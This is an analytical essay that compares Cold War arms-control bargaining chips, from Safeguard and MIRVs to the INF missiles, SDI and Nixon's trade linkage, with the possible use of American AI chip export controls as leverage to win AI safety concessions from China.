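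A writer in The Christian Science Monitor found it instructive that the only bargaining chip Washington traded away was one that Congress and the public had strongly opposed. A government can easily give up what few people at home want, but the other side then has less reason to make concessions in return.

### Multiple warheads

In the same years, the United States was developing multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile carry several warheads, each aimed at a different target. Schelling compared a missile with ten such warheads to an air base with ten aircraft, because an enemy could destroy all ten with one or two weapons. If both sides had such missiles, each would be tempted to strike first.

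Washington was ahead in multiple-warhead technology and did not trade it. *Diverting the Arms Race*, a Wilson Center paper, describes how State Department officials sought a ban but lost to opponents in the White House and the Pentagon. Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger misjudged how quickly the Soviet Union would develop multiple warheads of its own, and the paper concludes that their policy gave the Soviets the chance to overtake the United States.

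Kissinger then spent much of 1973 and 1974 trying to get Soviet concessions on the same weapons. In TIME's *The Detente Dilemma*, he recalls that in March 1974 the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev offered to let the United States have 1,100 missiles with multiple warheads and the Soviet Union 1,000. Kissinger asked for a wider margin because the Soviet Union had more missiles and bombers overall. Brezhnev at first refused. The 1979 SALT II treaty limited the number of these missiles, but the Senate never ratified it.

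While only the United States had the technology for multiple-warhead missiles, it could have offered to give up something the Soviet Union lacked. By 1974 the two sides could only negotiate how many of these missiles each would have. A ban might have failed anyway, because it would have been hard to check how many warheads a missile carried. Still, of the Cold War cases, this one should most worry a government that expects its technological lead to stay useful in negotiations.

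### The cruise missile

By the early 1970s the Soviet Union had caught up with the United States in strategic missiles and was pulling ahead, while members of Congress who wanted to cut defence spending opposed any attempt to regain superiority (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Decade of Détente*). Michael Krepon, co-founder of the Stimson Center, writes in Arms Control Wonk's *Cruise Missiles* (2010) that Nixon and Kissinger therefore looked for leverage in other weapons, including cruise missiles, which are small pilotless jets that can fly low enough to evade air defences.

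Krepon quotes William Clements, a senior Pentagon official, who recalled in 1977 that Kissinger had approved his idea of going ahead with cruise missiles. Clements talked about advances in guidance and electronics, not about the negotiations, so the two men may have wanted the missile for different reasons. Kissinger doubted its military use. In the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, a record of one of his staff discussions, he says "He can't destroy anything with that" about the defence secretary's plan for a conventional version launched from the sea.

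The armed forces came to like the cruise missile much more. In 1978 the New York Times called the programme the most extensive and expensive weapons development in the Defense Department's history. By 1982 the United States planned to buy more than 8,500 long-range cruise missiles.

The missile was also hard to limit by treaty. According to Huisken's study of its role in SALT II, nobody could reliably tell its range or warhead type by inspecting it or watching test flights. The negotiators settled for a protocol that banned deploying longer-range versions launched from land or sea, but only until the end of 1981. Kissinger had backed the missile when Washington was looking for something to trade. By the time the Senate considered the treaty, he had left office and wanted the Senate to declare that the United States would not extend the ban, according to TIME's *Kissinger’s testimony helps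 concentrate an emerging consensus*.

### The missiles in Europe

The best case for bargaining chips is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. In 1976 the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could hit Western European capitals from Soviet territory. American nuclear weapons in Europe had much shorter ranges. If the United States could answer an SS-20 attack only with an intercontinental strike, which would invite a similar strike on American cities, European governments could reasonably doubt that it would do so.

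In December 1979 NATO announced that it would deploy almost 600 American Pershing II ballistic missiles and ground-launched cruise missiles. Deployment would not start until 1983, and in the meantime the United States would try to negotiate equal limits with Moscow. NATO also said that it needed to modernise its forces even if Moscow limited its SS-20 missiles, so it presented the new missiles both as necessary and as open to negotiation.

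In November 1981 Reagan offered to cancel the deployment if the Soviet Union eliminated its SS-20s and two older types of missile. Moscow wanted a much looser arrangement that also counted American aircraft. In the summer of 1982 the American negotiator, Paul Nitze, explored a compromise with his Soviet counterpart on the walk for which *A Walk in the Woods, 1981–1984* is named, but neither government adopted it. NATO began the deployment in November 1983 despite large protests in Western Europe, and the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks.

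The two sides agreed in January 1985 to resume talks. Over the next two and a half years Mikhail Gorbachev gradually moved towards Reagan's original offer, and in December 1987 they signed a treaty banning all land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed about 1,750 missiles, roughly twice the 846 destroyed by the United States. Each side also admitted the other's inspectors to its missile sites and let them watch the gates of one assembly plant continuously.

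Cooper, a former Pentagon arms control official, cites colleagues who were sure that the American missiles had been decisive. One who had worked on the negotiations called the deployments "absolutely essential". A member of the National Security Council staff said that the Soviets became serious in 1985, even before Gorbachev took power, because they had failed to stop the deployment or divide NATO. Woolf replies that the immediate Soviet response to the missiles was to leave the talks. She attributes the change by 1987 to new leadership. Gorbachev wanted to transform the Soviet Union and reduce the burden of military spending, which gave him reasons to accept a deal his predecessors had refused.

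Given the dates, both of them could be partly right. The Soviet Union agreed to return to the talks two months before Gorbachev became leader, so he cannot explain that step, though Reagan's re-election and missile defence plans might. But it was Gorbachev who decided to accept a complete ban. Without the deployment, he would have had no American missiles to remove in exchange, and would have found the ban much harder to defend to his generals. The deployment probably made the trade possible but was not enough to bring it about.

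### Reagan's missile defence at Reykjavik

Reagan launched the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) in 1983 to develop defences that would make nuclear weapons obsolete. Many experts doubted that the research programme would work, but in October 1985 Moscow proposed cutting strategic nuclear forces by half if the United States halted it, and Gorbachev repeated the offer the following January (Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Soviet Arms Talks*).

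Some of SDI's supporters opposed trading it away on any terms. Another Heritage Foundation paper, written before Reagan's first summit with Gorbachev, argued that no conceivable Soviet reduction in offensive weapons would justify giving up or delaying the programme.

Reagan and Gorbachev met at Reykjavik in October 1986 and came close to agreeing to abolish nuclear weapons. Gorbachev insisted that the United States confine SDI to the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused, and they left without an agreement.

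In *Arms Control Lives Because We Kept SDI as Leverage* (1986), Colin Gray, who headed a national security institute in Washington, defended the refusal. He argued that SDI gave the West enormous leverage because Moscow suspected it could not counter the system. TIME's *The Dangers of a Nuclear-Free World* instead credited SDI with saving nuclear deterrence from American recklessness at the summit. A compromise may have been available. According to The New York Review of Books, many observers thought the United States could promise to keep to a strict reading of the ABM Treaty for ten years.

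Gray's use of the word "leverage" is odd, because leverage normally gets a negotiator something he wants, and at Reykjavik Washington would not give up SDI even for a far larger offer than anyone had expected. Moscow may have concluded that SDI was not negotiable. The INF Treaty of 1987 and the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 both went ahead without limits on it. A defender of Gray could say that fear of SDI produced these concessions without the United States giving anything up. It is at least as likely that Gorbachev wanted the cuts anyway and dropped a condition he could not get.

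China's behaviour between Geneva and Lima in 2024 followed a similar pattern on a smaller scale. A demand that one side presents as a condition may turn out to be only a preference.

### Whether the chips caused the concessions

Woolf mainly objects to how people argue for bargaining chips. They start with a successful treaty, look back for earlier military spending and assume that the spending produced the treaty. Nobody can test whether the negotiations of the 1970s would have succeeded without Safeguard. The START negotiations are evidence against the assumption, since they made no progress while Reagan's defence budgets were rising fastest. They took nine years, partly because the two sides had to agree on how to count the new American weapons.

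The MX, a large multiple-warhead missile, is Woolf's clearest example of a supposed bargaining chip that was never really one. In 1983 a presidential commission recommended deploying it in vulnerable silos, partly to win reductions in Soviet heavy missiles. She finds no evidence that the administration ever planned to cancel it, and START did not restrain it. The United States agreed to give it up in START II in 1993, but the Soviet Union had collapsed by then.

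Cooper concedes that causes are hard to establish, but he offers an argument that does not depend on any single treaty. In the late 1960s, Washington led in nuclear forces and proposed freezing them and banning missile defences, where Moscow was ahead. Moscow preferred equal reductions and wanted to leave defences out. By the early 1980s, the Soviet Union had the larger force and feared American progress on defence. The two governments had swapped positions, with Moscow favouring a freeze and limits on defence and Washington calling for equal reductions.

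This is good evidence that governments choose their arms control proposals to suit their relative strength. It also fits the suspicion that China would reject a freeze on AI development while it is behind and expects to catch up. But it does not show that building a new weapon makes the other side settle. A government that feels its position weakening can also build more weapons, as the Soviet Union often did.

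Even a bargaining chip that works may cost too much. Schelling asked his readers to suppose that the chance of a disarmament agreement was 10 per cent without the MX missile and 30 per cent with it, a difference he thought implausibly large. If the United States paid for the missile whether or not an agreement followed, the agreement would have to be worth more than five times the missile's cost to justify buying a 20-point increase in its chances (1 divided by 0.2). Chip controls pass this test more easily, because a government that already wants them does not need the hope of a bargain to justify them.

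### Trade with the Soviet Union

The trade that Nixon promised the Soviet Union is closer to a chip export than any of these weapons. In an essay from the same Foreign Affairs collection, the historian John Lewis Gaddis describes Nixon's policy of linkage as an offer of trade, credit and technology. In return, Nixon wanted Moscow to limit strategic weapons, help manage crises in the developing world and help the United States leave Vietnam. The two governments signed a trade agreement in 1972 that would have given Soviet goods the same low tariffs as goods from most other countries.

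Senator Henry Jackson and his allies in Congress then added another condition. Under the Jackson–Vanik amendment, part of the Trade Act of 1974, the Soviet Union would get the credits and lower tariffs only if it let more people emigrate, especially Jews. In January 1975 Moscow refused to bring the trade agreement into force on those terms.

Gaddis stresses that Nixon had meant the agreement as a reward for Soviet cooperation on Berlin, SALT, the Middle East and Vietnam. From Moscow's point of view, Congress was adding a new condition to a reward the Soviet Union had already earned. Jackson could reply that Congress had never agreed to Nixon's terms, and that the freedom to emigrate mattered more to him than Soviet help on other questions. Both positions are reasonable, but as a result Washington did not reward the Soviet Union for its earlier cooperation and did not secure freer emigration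 on its own terms.

Linkage might have disappointed Nixon even without Jackson. Gaddis thinks the administration probably expected too much of it, since Soviet leaders had made clear they would go on competing in the developing world. He concludes that nobody can give a final verdict on the principle, because Nixon and Kissinger were never able to decide what to link to what or deliver the rewards they had promised.

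The amendment suggests that Congress could endanger a chip deal without banning sales outright. It might accept a sale in exchange for safety tests and then also require progress on Taiwan, human rights or the drug trade. Each demand could be worthwhile, but Beijing would be right to ask who could tell it all the conditions for a sale.

One way to avoid this is to have no formal agreement. Schelling noted that the United States and the Soviet Union had stayed roughly within the limits of SALT II although it was never in force, and argued that reciprocated restraint can work as well as a treaty. Washington could hold back a new chip rule while China took some safety measure, and neither would have to call it a trade. But Schelling also came to think that the ABM Treaty had been useful because it ended the argument in Congress over missile defence. An unwritten understanding about chips would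 not end the argument there over export controls.

### When a trade can work

These cases suggest a few conditions for a successful trade, which are easier to see in symbols. Let H be what the measure is worth to the country that holds it, and C what the other side's concession would be worth to that country. Let R be what the other side would gain from the removal of the measure, and K what the concession would cost it. The holder will trade only if C is greater than H, and the other side only if R is greater than K. The other side will also refuse to pay if it expects the holder to drop the measure anyway, so H has to be above zero and the other side has to know it. Together:

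0 < H < C and K < R

Woolf writes that a weapon cannot be both a sign of commitment and an expendable bargaining chip. On this reasoning it can be both, but only if the holder thinks it is worth keeping and values the concession more.

H also reflects more than one person's opinion. A president may think a weapon is worth little, while the people who build or operate it think it is worth a great deal and may be able to stop him from trading it. Krepon makes this point about nuclear policy in Arms Control Wonk's *What Went Wrong with Arms Control?* (2013), saying that American and Soviet leaders listened to weapons laboratories, military services and missile manufacturers rather than to Schelling. The table applies the conditions to the Cold War cases.

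| Measure | Did Moscow want it gone, or want the benefit? | Would Washington have kept it? | Would Washington give it up? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard | Probably | Doubtful, given the votes in Congress | Yes | Both sides limited missile defences |
| Multiple warheads | Probably, until it had its own | Yes | Not while it was ahead | Both sides deployed them |
| Cruise missiles | Yes | Yes | Less and less as they improved | Only those launched from the ground were given up |
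| Missiles in Europe | Yes | Yes, as the deployment proved | Yes, for a complete ban | Both sides destroyed them |
| SDI | Yes | Yes | No | Research continued |
| Trade benefits | Yes, but not at Congress's price | Yes | Nixon would; Congress wanted more | Moscow rejected the agreement |

The missiles in Europe meet the conditions best, and they produced the largest exchange. Safeguard is a partial exception, because Moscow agreed to limits even though it had reason to doubt that Congress would pay for the system. Six cases are too few to prove a rule, particularly when the conditions were inferred from the outcomes of those same cases.

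Whether China wants a concession on chip controls depends on which control Washington offers to relax. Beijing has kept out most of the H200s it could have had, while HBM, chipmaking tools and rented computing would be worth much more to it. But any of these offers could fail. Cooper argues that a government that sees its weakness as temporary will take a hard line in negotiations, and he cites China's weakness in nuclear forces as an example. Chinese leaders who expect to catch up in chips have the same reason to wait.

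The Trump administration has trouble with the middle of the inequality. By licensing the H200 for a share of the revenue, it suggested that it placed very little value on keeping that chip from China, which leaves China no reason to offer concessions for it. It calls the most advanced chips crown jewels, which suggests that no concession on AI safety would be enough to obtain them, so China has no reason to offer one for those either. A control suited to bargaining would lie somewhere between these two, and the November rule on remote access may come closest. Beijing objected to it loudly, the administration went ahead anyway, and the rule lets officials approve licences case by case.

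In 1979 NATO also announced that it would deploy missiles in four years and said what the Soviet Union could do to prevent it. Washington has not tried this with chips. BIS published the November rule without saying on what terms it would withdraw it. If a control came with such an offer, Beijing would at least know what it could get by cooperating. The offer could also fail, as NATO's did at first, when the Soviet Union responded to the missiles' arrival by leaving the talks for more than a year.

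Supporters of the controls in Congress and in American AI companies could find so many uses for them that no president could give them up, as the armed forces did with the cruise missile. Each time BIS extends the controls to a new good, it also gives some officials and companies an interest in keeping the extension.

### How a control differs from a missile

The comparison has limits, because a missile threatens harm while an export control withholds a good. The Soviet Union could not avoid being within range of the Pershing II, but China can refuse American chips and has largely refused the H200. An offer of chips works only if Beijing wants them, whereas a threat works even on a government that wants nothing from the United States except to be left alone.

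Relaxing a control also strengthens the other side more directly than scrapping a weapon does. When the United States destroyed its missiles in Europe, the Soviet Union became safer but got no new missiles. A shipment of chips would give Chinese developers more computing power, some of which they might use for the dangerous work the agreement was meant to limit. The United States did make Soviet missiles better able to reach American cities when it gave up a national missile defence, though, and Schelling thought that was the treaty's merit. But inspectors could count missiles on both sides and watch them being destroyed, whereas chips and safety commitments are too unlike each other for such a simple check.

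Commercial interests are also reversed with chip controls. Weapons makers earned money as long as the government kept buying, so they had every reason to oppose a trade, whereas Nvidia earns more when the government relaxes a control. Nvidia would support a bargain that let it sell more, but it would gain just as much if Washington relaxed the control for nothing in return, and it has lobbied for that. When a Cold War bargaining chip failed, it was typically because the United States kept the weapon instead of trading it, but Washington can also fail with chip controls by lifting them without getting anything in return.

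Unlike the Pershing II missile, which protected no Soviet manufacturer, the export controls shield Huawei from American competitors, so an offer to relax them may also meet opposition in China.

Substitutes for the restricted chips also weaken export controls, whereas the Soviet Union's hundreds of SS-20s did nothing to reduce the danger to Moscow from the Pershing II. Two American analysts whom Arms Control Wonk quotes estimated in 1977 that cruise missiles would force the Soviet Union to spend $10 billion to $15 billion on air defences. They counted that as an advantage, because the money would otherwise have gone to offensive weapons. By contrast, the money that China spends in response to chip controls goes into an industry that may eventually make the controls worthless.

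In this respect the multiple warheads are a closer parallel than the missiles in Europe, because Washington kept the technology while it was ahead and tried to bargain over it after the Soviet Union had caught up. Washington may still have years to trade its controls on memory and chipmaking tools, but the American officials who passed up a ban on multiple warheads also thought they had more time than they did.
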